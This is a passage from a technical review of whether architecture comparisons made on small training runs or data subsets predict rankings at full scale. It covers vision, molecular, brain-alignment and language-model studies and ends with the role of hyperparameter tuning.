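Other groups questioned whether transformers win when data are plentiful. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, matched or beat Swin Transformers of similar size when both were pretrained on ImageNet-22K. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained convolutional networks called NFNets on a much larger dataset of about 4 billion labelled images, tuning the learning rate separately for each length of training. The best reached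 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of pretraining on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Published ViTs had reached 90.2% to 90.45% with an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours.

Smith and colleagues argue that earlier studies made transformers look better by comparing them with weak convolutional networks, typically the original ResNet. But their own comparison uses published ViT results from a slightly different dataset, and NFNets were optimised for the chips used to measure compute. Still, it is hard to see a general advantage for transformers in these numbers. ViTs do overtake ResNets as data grow, but this is a result about particular designs. The near-tie at 4 billion images also fits the view of Bornschein and colleagues that the losses of large, well-tuned networks should approach the same minimum.

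Recent work still finds that built-in structure helps most when data are scarce. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) describes VIOLIN, a method that adds information about spatial layout to ViTs. VIOLIN helped only marginally when base-sized networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but substantially when networks with hundreds of millions of weights were fine-tuned on limited data. An ablation of VIOLIN on a small subset would therefore overstate how much it helps on a large dataset.

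### Rotation symmetry in geometric data

Locality is only roughly true of images because distant parts can be related, so a network that assumes it may eventually be held back. Rotation symmetry, by contrast, holds exactly for molecules and colliding objects, so a network that builds it in rules out no correct solution in principle and might keep its lead however much data there is.

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest test in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*. They trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide in a simulation, one standard and one with built-in symmetry under rotations, translations and reflections. They varied the amount of training data over five orders of magnitude while keeping the compute fixed. The symmetric network was better throughout, and its lead widened as the dataset shrank. The standard network caught up on small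 datasets if it trained for thousands of passes and saw a newly rotated, shifted or reflected copy of each example at every pass. When data were practically unlimited, such copies made no difference, and the symmetric network stayed ahead.

They also varied the compute with practically unlimited data. The best loss for a budget of $C$ operations was

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{symmetric}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}.$$

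The symmetric network had about half the loss of the standard network at every budget from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. The standard network has the larger exponent, and the crossing formula, which works for compute as well as for data, gives a crossing near $10^{27}$ operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. The confidence intervals of the two exponents overlap, so the curves may never cross. The symmetric network also used its processors less efficiently, so its advantage in actual training time would be smaller than the operation counts suggest.

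*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* reports a lead that widens as data grow. The study trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules, in a single pass through the data, and fitted the formula for $L(P, n)$ given above. The table shows how fast the error fell when data were the limiting factor.

| Network | Built-in geometry | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | none | 0.31 |
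| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the atoms | 0.39 |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 |
| eSEN | more detailed features that rotate with the atoms | 0.75 |

With these exponents, ten times as much data would roughly halve the plain network's error but cut eSEN's by 82%. Convolution's advantage on images, by contrast, shrank as the data grew.

The fits also imply that GemNet-OC and eSEN, two of the networks with built-in geometry, change rank as compute grows. With compute $C$ in quadrillions of operations, the best loss is $0.488\,C^{-0.255}$ for GemNet-OC and $0.703\,C^{-0.403}$ for eSEN, so GemNet-OC is better below about 12 quadrillion operations and eSEN is better above. A group with a small compute budget would reasonably choose GemNet-OC, but that choice would be wrong for large training runs.

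Other researchers disagree that symmetry matters more at scale. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) trained the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a network without built-in rotation symmetry, on large materials datasets. PET was as accurate as the best symmetric networks and very fast to run, though networks without built-in symmetry often need more passes through the data. *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Graph Priors* (2025) reports that a plain transformer learned to predict forces that rotate almost exactly with the molecule (cosine similarity above 0.99). Qu and colleagues later found much the same for AllScAIP.

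Bigi and colleagues offer a way to estimate which symmetries a network can learn. They count how many altered copies of a structure would cover a symmetry at a resolution of 0.1 ångström, the scale at which the energy changes noticeably. For rotations of an atom's surroundings, with a radius of 4 ångströms, the number is

$$\frac{4\pi \times 4^2}{0.1^2} \approx 20{,}000.$$

A large dataset can supply enough examples to cover rotations, especially if it contains similar atomic surroundings in many orientations. Covering translations would take about a million copies even in a small repeating cell. Covering every ordering of 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30!, or about $10^{32}$, which no dataset can provide. This explains why nearly all current networks build in the symmetries under translation and reordering, while designers still argue about whether to build in rotation.

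Building in rotation symmetry can also limit what a network can fit, in a way that more data cannot fix. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) explains that symmetric networks describe directions with a series of increasingly fine angular patterns. Compute grows steeply with each further pattern, so designers cut the series short, which keeps the symmetry exact but loses the finer patterns. Abbott and colleagues tested this with MACE, a symmetric network, on electronic properties of slightly distorted gold crystals. When the series was too short, MACE couldn't fit the finest angular components at all. It fitted some intermediate ones on the training structure, but on new structures it often did no better than predicting zero.

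The number of passes through the data doesn't fully explain the disagreement. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry* also includes runs with 100 passes over 1% of the molecules, and eSEN's lead over the plain network still grew with compute. The choice of unconstrained network probably matters more. The plain network in that study was a simple message-passing design, because ordinary transformers trained unstably. PET is a transformer that its designers had adapted for large datasets. A weak representative can make a whole class of architectures look worse than it is, as the original ResNet did in image recognition. None of these studies has shown the ranking of a symmetric and an unconstrained network reversing as the subset of a single dataset grows.

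Evidence from image classifiers also suggests that scale can substitute for built-in symmetry, though not completely. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how consistently the outputs of 410 classifiers respond when the input is transformed. Larger datasets, larger networks and modern training recipes all improved consistency much more than an architectural change designed to improve it. But the classifiers were less consistent on test images than on training images, and even less consistent on images unlike the training data.

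### Similarity to the visual cortex

Architecture differences can also be largest on small training sets for measures other than accuracy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) measured how well the internal features of more than 600 image networks predict brain recordings from monkeys and people looking at the same images. This measure, called alignment, is a correlation corrected for noise in the recordings.

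The architectures differed most in alignment after little pretraining. CORnet-S, a recurrent convolutional network modelled on the visual system, had high alignment almost from the start, while ViTs lagged. With more pretraining the gaps narrowed, and some ViTs overtook CORnet-S.

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained networks on 1 to 300 images per class and on the full datasets. ResNets and EfficientNets had high alignment before any training, while ConvNeXt and ViTs needed far more data before their alignment began to rise. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so the split was not simply between convolution and attention. Training recipes may have contributed to the difference, since ConvNeXt and the ViTs used their designers' own recipes and the other networks shared a standard one.

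These results fit the pattern that built-in assumptions matter most when data are scarce, so a large gap between two architectures on a small subset doesn't guarantee that their order will hold on the full dataset. However, the results measure alignment with brain data, and a network can predict neural recordings well while classifying images badly. They therefore don't show that the accuracy rankings of the same networks would reverse.

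## Do small training runs pick the right language-model architecture?

A small training run for a language model usually uses less text, fewer parameters (weights) and a shorter context, which is the amount of text the model can take in at one time. Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a small run and a large run rank two designs differently, any of these three differences could be the cause, so it matters which of them each experiment varied.

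Text and parameters shrink together because of the way developers budget compute. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, a public platform for comparing language-model designs, write the compute of a run as

$$C = M D,$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $M$ is the number of operations per token, about six times the number of parameters. Each budget $C$ has a best split between the two, and both grow with the budget, so a group that cuts the budget usually cuts both. Training 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Training 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $5 \times 10^{22}$, or 60 times as many.

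The ranking hypothesis of Bornschein and colleagues is little help here, because nearly all language models still gain from more weights.

### Ten designs with the same amount of text

Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten architectures at several sizes, from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They trained every model for about 524,000 steps on the same collection of English web pages, then fine-tuned it on tests of language understanding.

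They report that the best architecture depends on model size. The table gives the pretraining loss of eight of the architectures at the smallest size, "tiny" (11 to 27 million parameters), and at "large" (740 million to a billion, except for the Universal Transformer, which has 283 million).

| Architecture | Loss, tiny | Loss, large |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with gated linear units | 2.35 | 1.56 |
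| Transformer with a mixture of softmaxes | 2.37 | 1.56 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.62 |
| Plain Transformer | 2.47 | 1.61 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 1.76 |
| Funnel Transformer | 2.58 | 1.69 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.73 | 1.67 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.16 |

Four of the 28 pairs change order between the two sizes and one pair ends in a tie, so Kendall's tau is about 0.69. All four reversals are in the middle of the table. The two best designs and the worst one keep their places, so training at the tiny size would have been enough to find the design with the lowest loss among these eight.

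Performer approximates attention so that its compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It ranked last at both sizes, but it fell further behind as the networks grew. From "base" (about 220 million parameters) to "large", the pretraining loss, which Tay and colleagues report as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 2.7% for Performer and 8.4% for the plain Transformer. The tiny run gave the right order but understated how large the gap would become.

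Models with similar pretraining loss could also perform very differently after fine-tuning. At the tiny size, lightweight convolutions had a loss only 0.03 worse than the plain Transformer's, but they scored 51.1 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with the Transformer's 69.3. The Evolved Transformer, an architecture found by automatic search, beat the plain Transformer by 0.2 points on the harder SuperGLUE tests at the tiny size but trailed it by 3.2 points at the largest.

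Some of these reversals are probably noise. On SuperGLUE, the Transformer with gated linear units was 0.5 points ahead of the plain one at the "base" size, 4.0 behind at "large" and 1.4 ahead at the largest size. An architecture is unlikely to fall behind and then pull ahead again as models grow, so one fine-tuning run probably went badly. All the models shared one optimizer and learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some designs better than others.

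### From 100 billion tokens to a trillion

Small runs can also be too noisy to rank designs. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared designs with 1.3 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens, a typical scale for university research. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the text could move benchmark accuracy by 2–4%, more than the gap between most of the designs.

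One of the designs that got lost in this noise was the Canon layer, which Allen-Zhu had introduced. In a Transformer, attention is the only way to move information from one token to another, even if the information is just one token back. A Canon layer adds a direct connection between neighbours. If $h_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the network, the layer computes

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{i=0}^{3} w_i \odot h_{t-i},$$

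where the $w$'s are learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose a text contains A followed by B, and later A again. To predict B, the network has to connect the later A with whatever followed the earlier one. A Canon layer writes the earlier A into the position of B beside it, and attention can then find that position by looking for A. Canon layers at four points in every block of a Transformer add at most 0.15% to its parameters.

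Part 4.2 of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes 64 further runs at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Sixteen compare a Transformer with and without Canon layers. The other 48 do the same for gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2, three linear models that replace attention with a fixed-size memory they update at every token. Allen-Zhu trained each model at its two or three best learning rates instead of repeating runs with different seeds, because one run at 8 billion parameters takes about 40,000 GPU-hours, worth roughly $100,000.

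The table gives the average accuracy in percent on 13 standard benchmarks after training on a trillion tokens, without and with Canon layers. The linear models already had one short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens, so their gains come on top of that mixing.

| Design | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 57.7 → 58.9 | 62.3 → 63.8 | 66.9 → 67.7 |
| Gated linear attention | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
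| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

Canon layers added 0.8 to 1.5 points to the Transformer. At each size, the worst run with them beat the best run without them. At 8 billion parameters, the Transformer with Canon layers needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. A group that relied on the 100-billion-token runs would have dropped Canon layers, a useful component.

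The Transformer with 1.3 billion parameters comes closest to isolating the effect of data, because its size stayed the same. Canon layers gave it no clear gain at 100 billion tokens and a gain of 1.2 points at a trillion. However, the text also changed, from filtered web pages to Nemotron-CC, which includes passages that a language model has rephrased. Nvidia, which made Nemotron-CC, trained models of 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on Nemotron-CC averaged 60.1 on ten benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, one of the collections used in the earlier runs. Changing the text therefore made several times as much difference as Canon layers, and Allen-Zhu does not claim to know whether the amount of text or its quality made the gain visible.

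The runs on one trillion and two trillion tokens are easier to compare because both used text from Nemotron-CC. Canon layers added 1.2 points to the 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer after one trillion tokens and 1.0 after two, so the version with Canon layers ranked higher both times. But the longer runs used only twice as much text, and the batch sizes and learning rates also differed.

The ranking of the four designs without Canon layers depended on model size when the training text was fixed at a trillion tokens. Three of the six pairs changed order between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, so tau is zero. Mamba2 was the best design at 1.3 billion but came third at 8 billion, 0.7 points behind Gated DeltaNet. With Canon layers, only one pair changed order, and the regret was 0.2 points. The four designs are so close that seed noise could explain some of the swaps. The linear models' training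 context also varied, from 16,384 tokens at the smallest size to 4,096 at the largest.

Results from the smallest models also overstated how much Canon layers help linear designs. Gated linear attention gained 2.8 points from them at 1.3 billion parameters but only 0.4 at 8 billion.

### Artificial tasks for very small models

Canon layers came out of much smaller experiments. Ordinary web text contains few examples of reasoning in several steps, so a small model trained on it never learns the skill, and every design scores close to chance. Allen-Zhu's answer in Part 4.1 is to train models on artificial text with as many examples as they need to learn one skill at a time. There are five tasks:

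- Depo tests the depth of reasoning. The text lists a set of items and the successor of each one, and the model has to name the item that comes $k$ steps after a given one, with $k$ up to 8 or 16.
- Brevo tests breadth. The text lists which items depend on which others, and the model has to name everything that a given item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- Capo tests how many facts the model can store in its weights. The facts come from up to 2 million invented biographies, each of which the model meets only 100 times.
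- Mano tests arithmetic in the head. The model has to evaluate nested expressions such as $(a \times b) + (c - d)$, modulo 23.
- Lano tests whether the model learns the hierarchical structure of a language.

The model must answer without writing out intermediate steps, because writing them out would turn an eight-step problem into eight easy ones and hide the differences between designs.

The designs performed very differently on these tasks. Adding Canon layers let gated linear attention follow four steps instead of one. When every design had Canon layers, linear models stored about 40% more facts than Transformers, but Transformers could reason two to four times as deeply. The models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and one run took 100 to 1,000 times less compute than a run on a trillion tokens of web text.

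Most of the predictions held in the 64 large runs. Canon layers improved the Transformer at every size. With Canon layers, gated linear attention scored within 0.3 points of Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate design, and beat Mamba2, as it had on the artificial tasks. Among linear models, gated linear attention was predicted to gain the most and Mamba2 the least. The predicted order held at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters but not at 3 billion, where Mamba2 gained more than Gated DeltaNet.

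The prediction about reasoning is still untested. For the large runs, Allen-Zhu wrote what may be the easiest two-step question. The prompt states three people's birth years and says that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and the model must give the birth year of someone in the second group. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that lead disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

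Allen-Zhu concludes that the artificial tasks are better than real training at telling architectures apart. That may be right for skills a model learns late, but it is hard to check, since confirming that Transformers are better at deep reasoning requires models large enough to learn such reasoning from ordinary text. I would trust the tasks more if another group had used them to predict a result it did not already hope for.

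### A weakness that the benchmarks missed

On the 13 benchmarks, linear models with Canon layers looked at least as good as Transformers. Allen-Zhu then tested whether the same models could look up a fact in their input. The prompt states five people's birth years in ordinary sentences, with unrelated Wikipedia text in between, and asks for the first person's year. Guessing one of the five years gives 20% accuracy.

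With no unrelated text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, about a page, Transformers still scored at least 99.5%, while the weakest linear model with 1.3 billion parameters fell to 72.5%. With 2,000 tokens, no linear model of any size scored above 73.3%. A model can have a higher benchmark average and still do much worse on this test. Among models with 8 billion parameters, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 on the benchmarks, and the Transformer with Canon layers averaged 67.1. With 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet found the right year 68.2% of the time, and the Transformer found it 98.2% of the time.

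A short context during training can't explain the difference, because the smaller linear models had trained on longer stretches of text than the Transformers. The linear models also had far more memory than they needed to store five names and years. Allen-Zhu suspects that they are slow to learn what to keep in memory while reading unrelated text, and does not rule out that they would learn it with ten times as much training.

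A common test of this skill also did not reveal the problem. In this test, a model must find a sentence about a "special magic number" hidden in filler text and report the number. All the models scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of filler, probably because such an odd sentence stands out.

The ranking on the birth-year test did not depend on model size. With 500 or 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the weaker Transformer beat the best linear model at 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters. A small run that included this test would therefore have ranked the two families correctly for this skill. But with 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, more than the context in which the Transformers had trained, the accuracy of the Transformer without Canon layers fell to 2.6% or less, and the best linear models beat it.

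### MiniMax and the return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, met a similar problem with a model that it intended to release. Full attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax combined layers of full and linear attention in an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, but went back to full attention everywhere in its next series, M2. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025), by the company's head of pretraining, Sun, reports that small hybrid models had matched full attention on the leaderboards of the time, which included a mathematics test, a test of long documents and MMLU. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning.

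This is Sun's account, not an experiment that others can check. Sun gives no scores or model sizes, and scaling up a model at a company like MiniMax normally means more training text as well as more parameters. But the account fits Allen-Zhu's results, in which linear models were weak at the kind of skill that standard benchmarks barely test.

MiniMax then developed tests for the weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match again. Sun doubts that the match would hold at a larger scale. Sun also says that an experiment run on last month's mixture of text might give the opposite result on today's mixture. If so, a ranking of architectures can go out of date even when the amount of data stays the same.

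MiniMax's technical report on the M2 series (2026) includes small ablations that compared expert sizes. M2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters are active for any one token. The ablations used models with 2 billion active parameters and 500 billion training tokens, compared with 29.2 trillion tokens for M2. Using 128 small experts instead of 32 larger ones raised the score on the mathematics test from 19.6 to 24.1, and on a programming test from 29.7 to 32.5. The MMLU score rose only from 39.8 to 40.2, well within the variation between random seeds that Allen-Zhu found for models of similar size. MiniMax adopted small experts for M2, but these scores can't show whether the gain persisted with five times the active parameters and 58 times the text.

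The second set compares two kinds of attention in models the size of M2. In the kind that needs less compute, some layers use a sliding window, in which each token can attend only to the tokens shortly before it. MiniMax continued pretraining the windowed versions for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
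| Mathematics | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Finding several facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating with material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

Model size was the same, so the length of the context made the difference. The two designs were tied on texts of 32,000 tokens and 18 points apart on texts of 128,000. Small research runs often use contexts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and could not have detected this gap, however they ranked the designs by loss. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sliding windows, though. Sun explains that the windowed models started from networks that had already learned to use distant context, and that continued training could hardly change this.

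After fine-tuning, the results were less clear. Full attention did better on a software-engineering benchmark (54.7 against 50.2) and on simulated customer service for a telecom company (32.5 against 21.0), but sliding windows did better on simulated customer service for a shop (67.5 against 62.3).

The company has since changed course again. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a small extra branch of the network scores blocks of 128 earlier tokens and picks 16 blocks. Each token then attends only to those 2,048 tokens, wherever they are in the text. At a context of a million tokens, this cuts the compute needed for attention by a factor of 28.

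Lai and colleagues compared sparse and full attention in models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The loss curves were almost indistinguishable, and the sparse model did better on 24 of the 30 benchmarks for which they report accuracy. Another model started with full attention and switched to sparse attention for the last 400 billion tokens. After further training on long texts, it scored 72.1 on one set of tests with 128,000 tokens, where full attention scored 72.0, and 45.9 on a second set, where full attention scored 46.5.

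Sliding windows did worse than full attention and a learned choice of blocks roughly matched it, so neither result is strong evidence about sparse attention in general. MiniMax released M3 with the new method. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), M3 has about 428 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers. It has almost four times as many active parameters as the network in the test, so the choice again relied on the ranking holding at a larger size. This time, the test at least included long texts and a much larger network than the 2-billion-parameter ablations.

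### Testing at several sizes before the main run

Some developers try to catch such reversals by testing each change on a series of increasingly large models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The test models ranged from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and the number of training tokens grew in proportion to the active parameters. Models with fewer than 500 million active parameters gave little useful information.

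To judge a change, Reflection AI first fitted a curve to the losses of the unchanged design,

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + c,$$

where $C$ is the compute and $b$ is negative. Suppose that the changed design reaches the loss $L$ with compute $C$. Solving the equation for compute shows how much the old design would have needed for the same loss, and dividing by $C$ gives the compute efficiency of the change:

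$$\text{CE} = \frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{L-c}{a}\right)^{1/b}.$$

A value of 1.1 means the old design would have needed 10% more compute. Reflection AI treated anything within 5% of 1 as noise and accepted a change only if it helped reliably across the ladder without hurting stability or benchmark scores. The measure is sensitive to small changes in loss. If $b$ were −0.2, a change that lowered the reducible part of the loss, $L - c$, by 1% would have an efficiency of $0.99^{-5}$, or about 1.05, which is right at the threshold.

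Good text is limited, so Beam's training repeated some of it, with 2.3 passes over the code and 1.7 on average. A small model needs so few tokens that it could train entirely on fresh text, which would make a design that handles repetition badly look better than it should. Reflection AI therefore shrank the text available to each model in proportion to its number of training tokens, so that the small models repeated it as often as Beam did.

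Beam's final loss matched the prediction from the ladder. This supports the method, but the match is for the whole recipe and doesn't show how often the small models correctly predicted the effect of a single change.

Wang and colleagues report numbers that allow a small check of a ranking. On ArchSpace, researchers first train a design at five compute budgets from $10^{18}$ to $10^{20}$ operations, increasing text and parameters together and keeping the context at about 8,000 tokens. They then fit a formula for the loss. In a second phase, they train a one-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens, which is far more text per parameter than in the first phase.

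Wang and colleagues did this for two existing designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3. Both use full attention in every fourth layer, and the layers in between use Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5 and sliding windows in OLMo3. The formulas predicted the loss of larger models, with up to about ten times the largest budget on the ladder, to within 0.5%. In the second phase, the predictions were less accurate:

| Design | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
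|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 2.526 | 2.488 |
| OLMo3 | 2.552 | 2.537 |

The formulas got the order right but predicted a gap of 0.026, about half the true gap of 0.050. Two designs separated by a tenth of that gap could easily have come out in the wrong order, since the errors were 0.6% for one design and 1.5% for the other. (Wang and colleagues also tuned the second phase for Qwen3.5 and reused the settings for OLMo3, which probably widened the measured gap.)

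The same limit applies to more accurate forecasts. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that an open research project used small models to predict the loss of a model with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion training tokens. The team registered the prediction before the run, and it was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The small models took 300 times less compute than the large one. Delphi is a single recipe, though, and ranking two recipes this way would require the difference between their losses to be larger than the errors of both forecasts.

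Rankings can also depend on when in training the runs are compared. When Wang and colleagues tried several learning rates for the billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the runs with low rates had lower loss for most of training, but a run with a higher rate overtook them when the learning rate fell at the end. The team therefore compares designs only after every run has completed its schedule.

Even a correct ranking by loss can be a poor guide to how much two designs differ in use. After the main training, the losses of the billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 models differed by only 2%. After both had trained on another 10 billion tokens with contexts of 64,000 tokens, Qwen3.5 scored 57.0 on a set of long-context tests and OLMo3 scored 36.1.

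## How much of the disagreement comes from poor tuning?

Many of the experiments in which rankings reversed gave every design the same hyperparameters. The GemNet-OC ablations, for example, used one learning rate throughout and a single run for each change. If such settings suit design A on a subset and design B on the full data, the ranking reverses even if A would win both times after proper tuning. Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning is the main reason small language-model experiments are misleading. They find that small models are far more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones, and think researchers rarely search long enough to find good settings.

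### Small models need a longer search

They trained language models with about 4 million to 268 million parameters on filtered web text. At each size they drew random combinations of seven settings, including the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero), and trained one model with each combination. The four smallest sizes had more than 800 runs each, and the largest had 64.

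They then fitted the formula $L(P, n) = L_\infty + A/P^{\alpha} + B/n^{\beta}$ from the discussion of capacity ceilings, with $n$ now the number of training tokens. $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and its training text become. They fitted the formula to the best runs at 4 to 34 million parameters and used the larger models to check its predictions.

The result depended mostly on how many settings they had tried at each size. With the best of 4 settings, the losses followed no usable law, and 16 were still too few. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly. With 256, it was accurate. Other choices mattered less. Six ways of counting a model's parameters all gave reasonable laws, for instance. With the full search and a learning rate that fell at the end of training, the law predicted the best loss at 268 million parameters to within about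 0.004 bits per character. (This unit is the loss divided by the number of characters, so it doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens.)

Good settings were rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

A short calculation shows why 16 settings fail and 256 succeed. Near the best settings, the loss rises with the square of the distance from them. If $\gamma$ settings matter, the combinations whose loss is within $\delta$ of the best fill a region with a radius proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$ and a volume proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$. A random combination therefore lands in it with probability $(\delta/w)^{\gamma/2}$ for some constant $w$. After $M$ random tries, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss is about

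$$w\,\Gamma\!\left(1+\tfrac{2}{\gamma}\right) M^{-2/\gamma},$$

where the gamma function $\Gamma$ equals 1 if $\gamma = 2$ and 2 if $\gamma = 1$. Lourie and colleagues estimate that $\gamma$ is about 2 in the smallest models and falls to 1 in larger ones. The shares of 7.9% and 28.1% then both give a $w$ of about 1.27, and the formula gives these rough gaps in bits per character, leaving out seed noise:

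| Settings tried | Gap at 4 million parameters | Gap at 134 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.005 | below 0.0001 |

For comparison, the billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and OLMo3 models on ArchSpace differed by 0.050 per token, or about 0.016 bits per character if a token is four or five characters long. Comparing two such designs at 4 million parameters with 16 settings each would mostly measure luck in the search. At 134 million parameters, 16 settings might be enough.

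Training a large model on more text made tuning much easier, but training a small model on more text, or adding parameters to a briefly trained model, hardly helped. So a researcher who trains a full-sized network on a small part of the data is working where good settings are rare, and comparing the result with full-data runs, where they are common.

### Does tuning change which design wins?

A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Allen-Zhu cites a study of new optimizers that, according to their designers, cut training by 29–50%. Against a well-tuned baseline, the reduction was at most 9%.

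But tuning can't explain every disagreement. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on 23 billion tokens, in its standard form and with each of 19 published changes. They scored the models on 12 benchmarks. The standard model's average score had a standard deviation of 0.21 points across seeds. After correction for the number of changes tested, only two were significantly better than the standard model, and five were significantly worse.

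They then repeated part of the experiment with 3 billion parameters. All seven promising changes that finished training still beat the standard model, so the smaller test was useful for finding good changes. But their ranking changed, and the best of the seven at 1.2 billion parameters came sixth at 3 billion. Each design had only one run at 3 billion parameters, so noise may account for much of the reshuffling.

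Zhao and colleagues deliberately used one recipe for all the designs. They argue that if each had its own search, nobody could tell whether the design or the tuning had made the difference. They also point to a similar study from 2021, in which 23 of 25 attempts to tune one unsuccessful design still left it behind the baseline. Lourie and colleagues would consider 25 attempts a short search, but these networks had more than a billion parameters, and Lourie's results suggest that tuning should matter less at that size. Allen-Zhu's comparison at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens supports this, because seed noise hid most of the differences even though the designs were carefully tuned. Poor tuning is thus a good explanation for contradictory results from very small networks, but a weaker one above a billion parameters.

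### Pre-norm against post-norm

Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that took the field nearly three years to settle. A Transformer contains normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a stable range. Each attention or feedforward layer $F$ adds its output to its input $x$, and the normalization can come after this addition or before $F$:

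$$\text{post-norm: } x' = \text{Norm}(x + F(x)), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } x' = x + F(\text{Norm}(x)).$$

The original 2017 Transformer used post-norm, which made training delicate. Pre-norm followed in 2018. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings, but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. In 2020, a theoretical analysis showed that pre-norm gives better gradients at the start of training, and pre-norm became the standard.

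To recover this answer from small models, Lourie and colleagues trained pre-norm models with 128 random settings at each of three sizes (4, 34 and 134 million parameters). Post-norm was harder to tune, so they tried 511, 512 and 128 settings at those sizes, respectively. The settings included the numbers of layers and attention heads. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the model's size, compute grows with the square of that size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. The whole experiment took about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters each.

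They examined the results with four diagnostics:

1. *Was the search thorough enough?* If it was, the lowest losses should follow the distribution that a quadratic surface with some random noise would produce. Both designs passed, but at 134 million parameters this pattern covered the best half of the pre-norm runs and only the best tenth of the post-norm runs.
2. *Does tuning get easier with size?* It did for pre-norm. For post-norm it got only slightly easier, and many runs still ended at a distinctly worse loss.
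3. *Does loss still track ability?* On several multiple-choice tests, accuracy followed the same trend with loss for both designs.
4. *Does a scaling law appear?* They fitted the laws at the two smaller sizes and checked them at 134 million parameters. Pre-norm followed its law very well and post-norm only reasonably well, which they attribute to tuning that was still incomplete.

Pre-norm also had the better law over the sizes they tested, and they concluded that it was the better design.

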